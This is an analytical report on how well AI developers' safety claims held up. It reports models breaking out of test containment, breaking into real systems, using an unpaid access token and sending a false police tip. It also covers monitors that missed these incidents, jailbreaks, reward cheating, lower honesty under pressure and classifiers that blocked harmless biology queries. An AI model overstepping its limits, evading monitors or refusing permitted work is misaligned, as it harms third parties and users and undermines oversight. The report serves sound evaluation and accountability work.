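Scoring a jailbreak is clearly a better way to decide how urgently to respond than asking only whether one exists. The Commerce Department's order cut off every user of a widely used model over outputs that much weaker models could produce. A regulator that had scored the finding first, and agreed with Anthropic's score, would have had little reason to act so drastically. Anthropic is also right that no leading developer could keep a model on sale if any narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall.

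The scale has weaknesses as a test of a developer's claims. A jailbreak's severity rating can fall because a competitor releases a stronger model with poor safeguards, even if the developer's own safeguards have not improved. A technique also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a powerful jailbreak that the Institute reports privately will score lower than the same jailbreak posted on a public forum. That is reasonable for ranking emergencies, but it makes the safeguards look more resistant to attack than they are.

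CNAS would have government bodies score jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic proposes that developers share the scale to grade reports and set their response. When a developer scores a jailbreak of its own product, outsiders can check breadth by trying the technique on more tasks. They are least able to dispute capability gain, the axis that can end the assessment, because it is much harder to check without the full technique, the unprotected model and a good knowledge of what other tools can do.

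### From "universal" to "critical"

The new vocabulary appears in the system card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Anthropic had said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It now wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and that the same remained true of Fable 5. In the system cards for both models, Anthropic describes jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

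The September claim is easier to satisfy. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, and it affects a model that offers a large capability gain. A universal jailbreak that took specialists two weeks to develop would contradict the June claim but probably not the September one. A high-severity jailbreak, one level below critical, would not contradict the September claim either. The card does not include the number of jailbreaks Anthropic had placed at each lower level.

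Anthropic still reported on universal jailbreaks in one place, the 74-hour test by Trajectory Labs. But the later card's account of outside testing covers only Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. It doesn't follow up on the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished attack on Fable 5, the most successful in the June card. The two cards do not show whether the Institute ever got the model to complete long tasks.

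The result of the Trajectory Labs test depends heavily on the grading. The contractor reported 11 candidate jailbreaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one consisted of work its policy allows. In the other ten, it found that each individual request was permissible, and six produced no working exploit. The remaining four produced a working exploit, with a second, weaker AI model supplying the critical steps.

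Anthropic's conclusion that nobody obtained an exploit from Fable 5.1 alone is consistent with this. But real attackers can also use two models, so it matters how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. It tested this in the Amazon case but reports no such test here.

The policy had also changed. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still blocks this for compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic notes that its current policy permits both. By September, therefore, behaviour much like that in the Amazon report, which had led to an export control in June, no longer counted as a jailbreak.

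The policy may well be right, since it helps defenders and the other tests found no working exploits. But because of it, a fall in reported jailbreaks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would not show that the safeguards had become harder to beat. In Anthropic's more direct test, which used an updated version of its automated attacker, the two models were comparably robust. The company had removed two tasks and added seven since June, so the new results cannot be compared with the earlier 5 per cent.

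### Harmless requests

Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 would block harmless requests. It wrote in the system card that it had prioritised the classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner. It also reported in the card that, on the consumer site, Fable 5 refused only 0.49 per cent of harmless test prompts, the same as Opus 4.8.

By 12 June, users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic was citing those complaints as a sign of their strength. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi estimated that something like 5 per cent of ordinary queries triggered the safeguards, about ten times the card's figure. He still thought the trade-off worthwhile, because the realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything.

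His number is one person's rough estimate, and it doesn't contradict the 0.49 per cent. Anthropic's test prompts were harmless questions on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas, not a sample of what programmers and biologists ask. The test also counted refusals. When a classifier sends a question to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 answers it, the user doesn't get an answer from the better model, but the test probably wouldn't count that as a refusal. The published figure therefore left out most of what users were complaining about.

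The gap was widest in biology. In June, Anthropic described the new biology classifiers as restricting access to "frontier research capabilities". Two months later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The block affected people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. Anthropic said a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

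For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85 per cent. Unless the new classifier also blocks many requests that the old one allowed, most of the earlier fallbacks must have been requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes to a weaker model.

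Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give the classifier's recall (the share of such research it catches) before or after the change. The 85 per cent figure could therefore reflect a classifier that is much better at distinguishing harmless from dangerous biology, or one that is more permissive with both. The company's description of the rewrite suggests better discrimination, but both recall figures would be needed to show how much greater permissiveness also contributed.

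## Incidents in deployed systems and what monitoring caught

The argument over Fable 5 was about what a jailbreak might let someone do. Other cases involve stolen data, abusive images, deaths, and models that entered real computer systems without permission. Developers had seldom published a figure for the safeguard involved, so few of these incidents can be checked against one. They are better evidence of who notices a failure and how long that takes.

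### Hacking with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report about a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation and built a classifier to look for similar activity.

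In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

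Neither case contradicts the published results for Constitutional Classifiers, which did not cover hacking. The failed safeguard was the model's refusal training. Monitoring caught both campaigns, but only after some victims had lost data. Nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic, and security researchers complained that its November report lacked the technical details they needed to check it.

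In a third case, hackers took 150 gigabytes of data from four Mexican state agencies, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Claude refused to help at first, but the hackers kept sending follow-up prompts until they jailbroke it. A test that scored only the first request would have counted the safeguard as a success. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but Bloomberg credited the discovery to an outside security company, Gambit Security. The stolen data reportedly covered 195 million taxpayer records, which is more than the population of Mexico, so the figure can't be a count of the people affected.

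Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. It tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation, which is closer to measuring harm than counting banned accounts. All the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so they provide no direct evidence about the stronger classifiers on Fable 5. The absence of Fable 5 cases is only weakly reassuring, because customers had access to the model for about two months of that period and Anthropic chose which cases to include.

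### Refusals in long conversations

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, saying that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

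Refusal scores usually come from single requests or short exchanges. Even accurate scores can be weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user who talks to it every day for months. OpenAI did not say in its statement how quickly the safeguards weaken or by how much, so readers could not adjust the published scores.

The family's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Both counts could be right, in which case the model responded well and the software detected the danger many times, but neither was enough to end the conversations or bring in another person.

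### Grok's image restrictions

In early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, including paying subscribers.

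Reuters then had nine reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another and ask for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, without any jailbreak. With so few requests, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such pictures in large numbers, although the separate chatbot still made them. X's announcement may have been roughly accurate about the account it named, but most readers would have taken it to cover Grok as a whole. Outsiders could establish this within weeks because the pictures were public and the test required only a few photographs. A hidden safeguard against hacking is much harder for them to check.

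### An account OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and its staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the shooting, it contacted the Canadian police and then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

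This account would count as a success in a recall figure for OpenAI's monitoring, because the software flagged it and reviewers acted. The earlier exercise in which OpenAI's reviewers banned every red-teamer also ended with the bans. Recall does not measure the referral threshold or whether the company recognises a returning user, and what happens after a ban depends on both.

Nobody knows whether a call to the police eight months earlier would have prevented the attack. Most of the additional referrals under a lower threshold would concern harmless users, since very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. OpenAI nevertheless told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would refer the same account under the new ones.

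### Claude on the open internet

Developers also monitor their models for actions nobody requested. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. In April 2026, the company published rates for some unrequested actions in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that card, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single outputs) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent, but found no overtly malicious actions.

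Those rates exclude any behaviour the monitor missed. Even a rate just under 0.01 per cent would mean almost 100 circumventions in every million completions.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown software flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days the agent broke into several outside computers to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in search of the answers to the test. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had compromised real systems, the earliest in April, according to Fortune (2026). The models were trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a network that was supposed to be simulated. Anthropic had told them in their prompts that they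 had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The search had missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system in January. Anthropic found it in August, in another set of runs with internet access, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

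That is fairly good evidence that few serious incidents remain in those records. It would be stronger if a reviewer other than Claude had read the flagged transcripts, because the result would leave out any kind of misbehaviour that Claude tends to excuse or overlook.

Routine monitoring had caught none of the four incidents. One had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found them only because a competitor had disclosed an incident and an outside reviewer needed transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives the reasons. The company had monitored its internal coding agents but had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It had relied mostly on a single layer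 of containment, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic reports that its automated monitors correctly flagged some training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. The environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company suspects that flaws of this kind in training environments contributed to the incidents.

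Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within a month. The Decoder reported that Anthropic at first classed them as infrastructure and operational errors, not alignment failures, because the models had reasonably assumed that the systems were simulated. By 31 August it believed that two alignment problems were also involved. The models had interpreted evidence of a real connection in a way that let them maintain the assumption, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. This matters for any estimate of risk because reconfiguring a network removes infrastructure and operational errors but leaves alignment problems, which stay with the model in its next environment.

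The models in all four incidents ran without the cybersecurity classifiers that protect Anthropic's released models, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. The incidents are therefore evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would notice if a model without those classifiers got out, but not against the block rates for Fable 5.

### The false police tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description.

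Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. It had not ruled out filling in and sending ordinary forms. The company found the false tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The tip never reached detectives because the police department's system, which was unrelated to Anthropic's safeguards, had marked it as spam.

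Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed on 9 October the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police, along with other cases, and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and that Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

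Anthropic's judgement of the impact seems right for the cases it found, but that judgement can't cover cases that remain in unread logs. When the company described the gaps in its monitoring on 31 August, the false tip had already been in its records for six weeks. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its tests. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, which suggests it accepts that the tools may miss new cases.

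### OpenAI's containment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned, so staged internal use worked as a safeguard in this case.

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in some training. The company used the time to harden and red-team its research environments and extend its monitoring. On 20 September, an internal research model still got limited internet access through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*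 (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The August statement described work OpenAI had done and did not predict that the environments would prevent escapes, so the September escape does not make it false. But anyone who read it as an assurance would have been proved wrong within about five weeks.

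OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This tests containment better than waiting for an accident, because the attacker is capable and is trying to break it. The results also suggest how much the August red-teaming could have missed.

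In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the new arrangements. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the Hugging Face case, however, the agent was active for five days, and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, so most of the delay in such incidents has come before anyone could have ordered a halt. OpenAI's monitoring is also meant to stop a job automatically when a model reaches the internet. The most important figure would be the share of such contacts that the monitoring detects.

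### Missing denominators

Calculating a safeguard's failure rate requires counting both its failures and the occasions on which it could have failed. Test runs leave a complete log, so in principle both counts are available for models' own actions. But three searches for unauthorised actions by Claude models produced very different rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the first, which comes from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Mythos 5.

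| Records searched | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's runs of a hacking challenge, with internet access deliberately enabled | 9 runs out of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of cybersecurity tests | 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents in some 481 million transcripts | About 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. The searches covered different models and counted different things (runs in one case, incidents in the others), but most of the gap comes from the denominators. All 43 of the Institute's runs gave the model a hacking task and a working connection, while in a vast number of the 481 million transcripts the model had no reason to attack anything, or no way to. The first row is the most relevant to what happens when a capable model without safeguards has both a reason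 and a way to attack, though it describes a single challenge.

A developer can count conversations, but it can't tell how many customers were attempting misuse, because an attempt that its classifiers and monitors miss looks like ordinary use. Suppose a company reports that it caught 50 hacking groups in a year. That would be 83 per cent of them if there were 60 among its users, but only 1 per cent if there were 5,000. The published report would be the same in both cases, and a rise to 100 the following year could mean better monitoring or more hacking groups.

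Developers also decide which incidents to publish. In May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed login details and got into websites belonging to three real companies during a security test. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Google says the model stopped each time. A company may have few published incidents because its models are safe, its monitoring is weak or it chooses not to disclose them. After Anthropic's October report, US officials said that AI firms must notify the parties affected by such incidents, but this would not necessarily inform the public.

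Even a fully disclosed catch is ambiguous evidence of how well a company's safeguards work. Anthropic's monitoring caught the August 2025 extortionist, but only after its refusal training had failed at least 17 times. To judge the two safeguards together, an outsider would need to know when the first harmful request arrived, when the first victim lost data and when the first alert went off. Counting disclosed incidents also makes companies look less safe when they search more thoroughly. Anthropic's total rose from three to four between July and September 2026 because it had searched more of its records and found an incident older than the other three.

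## Whether the errors lean towards optimism

If developers' estimates were imprecise but unbiased, their safeguards would later prove better than claimed about as often as worse. With systematic optimism, they would prove worse more often than better. Measuring that optimism requires comparing claims with outcomes, using the same rules for every company.

### Ten claims scored

Each claim is judged by its published wording and stated limits, regardless of the impression it left. A later outcome contradicts a claim if it involves the same version of the safeguards, the same threshold and the same kind of attacker, and shows the claim to be false. A company can also contradict its own claim by revising it. A claim has held so far if a test by someone outside the company could have contradicted it but did not. All other claims, including those with no known outcome, count as not comparable.

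A later jailbreak doesn't change what the first testers found, so this section counts a null result as a prediction that similar effort against the same version would also find nothing. It excludes aims, and also warnings that no event could prove wrong.

| Claim | Type | Later outcome | Time between | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023: GPT-4 is 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests | Comparison | Users posted jailbreaks; no known outside repeat of the test | No matching outcome | Not comparable |
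| Anthropic, February 2025: no universal jailbreak of the prototype classifiers in over 3,000 hours | Null result | A public demo with looser classifiers produced one | 1 week | Not comparable |
| OpenAI, April 2025: the biology monitor caught 98.7% of unsafe red-team conversations | Measured rate | None known | No outcome | Not comparable |
| OpenAI, July 2025: users "cannot cause severe harm" with ChatGPT agent by the routes considered | Judgement | The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal attacks; no such harm is known | Weeks | Not comparable |
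| X, January 2026: new measures stop the Grok account from sexualising photographs of real people | Repair | Reuters found that the account had largely stopped, but the separate chatbot had not | Under 3 weeks | Held so far |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Fable 5 has the company's strongest safeguards yet | Comparison | 0DIN and Franco both had less success against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8 | 3 days (0DIN), under 6 months (Franco) | Held so far |
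| Anthropic, June 2026: no tester found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 | Null result | None of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks was universal | Under 2 months | Held so far |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Fable 5's classifiers should withstand "several days" of expert attack | Forecast | The Institute got single answers within hours and some multi-step work about two days later, but the test ended early | Same document | Not comparable |
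| OpenAI, July 2026: about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol will break the harassment policy | Explicit probability | No known count | No outcome | Not comparable |
| Anthropic, July 2026: operational errors, not alignment failures, explain its models' break-ins during tests | Judgement | Anthropic added two alignment problems to the explanation | About 1 month | Contradicted as stated |

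One claim failed, three held and six can't be scored. That is too little evidence to show that developers are systematically optimistic, but it doesn't rule that out either, because a narrowly worded claim is more likely to hold. X's statement, for example, held only because it covered the Grok account and left out the chatbot.

A looser measure is whether the outcome would have surprised a reader who took the claim at face value. In five rows it would have been a bad surprise: the 2025 demo, ChatGPT agent, Grok, the "several days" forecast and the break-ins. In no row would it have been a good one. The outcome matched the claim in two rows, both about Fable 5, and the other three rows have no informative outcome. If good and bad surprises were equally likely, the chance of all five being bad would be 1 in 32.

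That calculation overstates the evidence. The ten claims are not a random sample, and when a safeguard works better than promised, there is usually nothing to report. In two of the five cases, the unfavourable evidence came from the Institute's experts, who had skills and access that few attackers have. The table also can't be used to rank companies, since half its entries are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic publishes so much.

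### Possible causes of optimism

Developers may test their safeguards against weaker attacks than those they will later face. The clearest evidence comes from academic defences, where stronger attacks defeated seven of nine in 2018, one of them only partly, and all thirteen in 2020. OpenAI's 98.7 per cent figure left out attackers who try a new approach after being blocked, but no later outcome shows how much that mattered. Anthropic's tests also missed weaknesses that government experts found. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that these experts found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences and used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. Company tests therefore probably understate what the best attackers can do, though they may overstate what ordinary misusers can do, because paid bounty hunters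 are more skilled.

People also treat null results as proof that a safeguard works. Sharma and colleagues concluded in 2025 that "defending against universal jailbreaks while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable", but no single system had yet been shown to be both robust and practical to deploy. The null result came from a prototype that was too strict for commercial use, and the evidence of viability came from a later version that had been tested only automatically.

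Similarly, ITPro quoted a sentence about the 1,000-hour bounty from Anthropic's launch statement for Fable 5, and that sentence doesn't mention that the target was Opus 4.8. The null result for Fable 5 has held anyway, so weak evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion.

Companies also usually set their own threshold for success. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, but Anthropic's announcement counted only jailbreaks that worked on all ten queries. With a threshold of seven, the nine best reports might have counted as successes, which would have changed the headline result.

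The level of a threshold can matter more than errors in applying it. In the 2025 demo, the automatic grader refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed only 0.26 per cent of results. In the cases listed in the table, thresholds set by the company have more often made claims hard to contradict than made them false.

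Companies regularly describe a new model's safeguards as their "strongest" or "most robust" yet, as their commercial incentives would predict. They have also published plenty of bad news, which those incentives should discourage. OpenAI disclosed that the Institute had jailbroken GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic's launch card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights this as a regression. In its next card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

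Incentives may have more influence on who tests and which results are published. The 2025 announcement includes thanks to Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK institute for attacking other prototypes, but none of their results. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the UK institute had early access to Mythos 5 but not to Mythos 5.1, so there was one less chance to check that improvement independently.

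The last suspected cause is the assumption that layers of defence fail independently. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Anthropic made a similar argument for Fable 5. None of the ten claims is based on multiplying the failure rates of separate layers, so the table can't be used to test this cause. Other evidence is mixed. When a hacker got past Fable 5's refusals, the classifiers reportedly kept working. But one jailbreak of GPT-5.5 produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query in the test, despite several layers of defence.

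### The case against a general bias

Developers often say in advance that their safeguards will fail. In its post on restoring Fable 5, Anthropic called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model and predicted many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. In February 2025 it had said it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. Most of the later jailbreaks would not have surprised anyone who took these warnings seriously. But the warnings give no rates or dates, so they do little to correct a reader's estimate of how soon or how often safeguards will fail.

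Companies also err towards caution, which hurts legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and knowingly stopped many harmless cybersecurity requests. It would have had less reason to do this if it had trusted its classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Outsiders can also be too pessimistic, as Moussouris apparently was when she predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

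Some safeguards have held up in independent tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in four of the six models it compared, although its attacks didn't adapt to the models' answers. Safeguards have also become harder to break in some cases. When the Institute compared two systems' biological safeguards, the later system took about 40 times as long to break, so a developer who claimed progress over that period would have had some support.

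Failures attract more attention than successes. During the 2025 demo, The Decoder reported that someone had bypassed all the security mechanisms within six days, but it also quoted Anthropic's Jan Leike saying that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. A reader who saw only the first part would have thought the system weaker than the evidence then showed. That impression turned out to be broadly right, because Anthropic confirmed a universal jailbreak a few days later.

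Many reported jailbreaks also give attackers little help. Weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. After the independent hacker's announcement in June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. These cases are a reason not to count every jailbreak as a failed estimate, though the argument would be stronger if someone other than the developer had judged the capability gain in both cases.

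On this evidence, the published measurements have mostly been accurate for the tests they describe, but the broader conclusions that companies and readers draw from them are optimistic. The record is too short to show how large the resulting error is, but two older industries have had decades to measure similar errors.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. He found, in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

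NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if management's estimate had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' had been.

Estimates of the main engine's failure probability differed in a similar way. NASA management again said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engine, said 1 in 10,000, about 33 times lower than the 1 in 300 given by engineers at NASA's Marshall centre. An independent engineer consulting for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

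Feynman also described how earlier successes misled officials. The rubber seals in the booster rockets were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights. Officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three.

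The definition of failure also changed. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some at NASA argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Anthropic's change from reporting "universal" jailbreaks to reporting "critical" ones similarly lowers the count, although Anthropic has a better argument for grading severity than NASA had for ignoring cracks.

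By calculations made decades later, even the engineers had been far too optimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper report reposted by collectSPACE gives the odds from NASA's analysis as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

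The retrospective figures come from a model, though, and may be too high. The odds published on collectSPACE imply only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 shuttle flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the true risk may have been between the engineers' estimate and the retrospective one.

The estimates made in between did not improve steadily.

| Date | Estimated chance of losing the crew, per flight | Basis |
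|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Analysis that made more use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk model covering part of the system |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar model, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk models after the loss of *Columbia* |

An outside analyst had therefore produced a reasonable figure three years before *Challenger*. According to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*, NASA put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 145 when it lost *Columbia* in 2003, about half the actual loss rate over the whole programme. Formal analysis had reduced the error from a factor of more than a thousand to a factor of about two.

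NASA might have found the problem earlier if it had kept analysing risk. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* argues that early risk estimates for the Apollo programme were disturbingly high and that NASA stopped making them to avoid public concern. The Shuttle's designers then also avoided such analysis. AI companies that publish no probability of harm have the same gap, whatever their reasons.

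Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the *Challenger* accident was about five times what a detailed analysis could have shown then. The difference came mainly from dangers that engineers knew about but underrated, such as seals failing in the cold.

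New systems fail most often. Benjamin and colleagues counted 21 failures in the first five launches of 15 rocket families, a rate of 28 per cent, compared with a long-run rate of about 7 per cent. The chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. AI companies replace models and classifiers within months, so their safeguards may be in this early period for much of the time they are in use.

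### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor's core will suffer serious damage. They list the sequences of faults that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the figures. In 1966, General Electric estimated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe because it expected each of three subsystems to fail once in a hundred years. That estimate is correct only if the three fail independently.

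Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, shows how wrong it can be to assume that failures are independent. The Fukushima plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

Raju compared makers' estimates for new nuclear reactors with the industry's record. Westinghouse predicted one core-damage accident per 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000, and Areva predicted one per 1.4 million for its EPR. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) The industry's observed rate was hundreds of times higher, however one counts the accidents.

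| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, to the end of 2012 | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Benjamin and colleagues, core melts only | 3 | 15,080 | About 5,000 |
| United States only | 1 | About 3,840 | About 3,840 |

The choice of which accidents and reactors to count changes the rate by a factor of more than two. Raju counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately because each contributes its own years to the total, whereas Benjamin and colleagues count them once because they had one cause. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* also counts Fukushima once but includes more kinds of core damage, and gets 10 events in about 19,000 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy nevertheless considers the real risk significantly lower than this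 rate.

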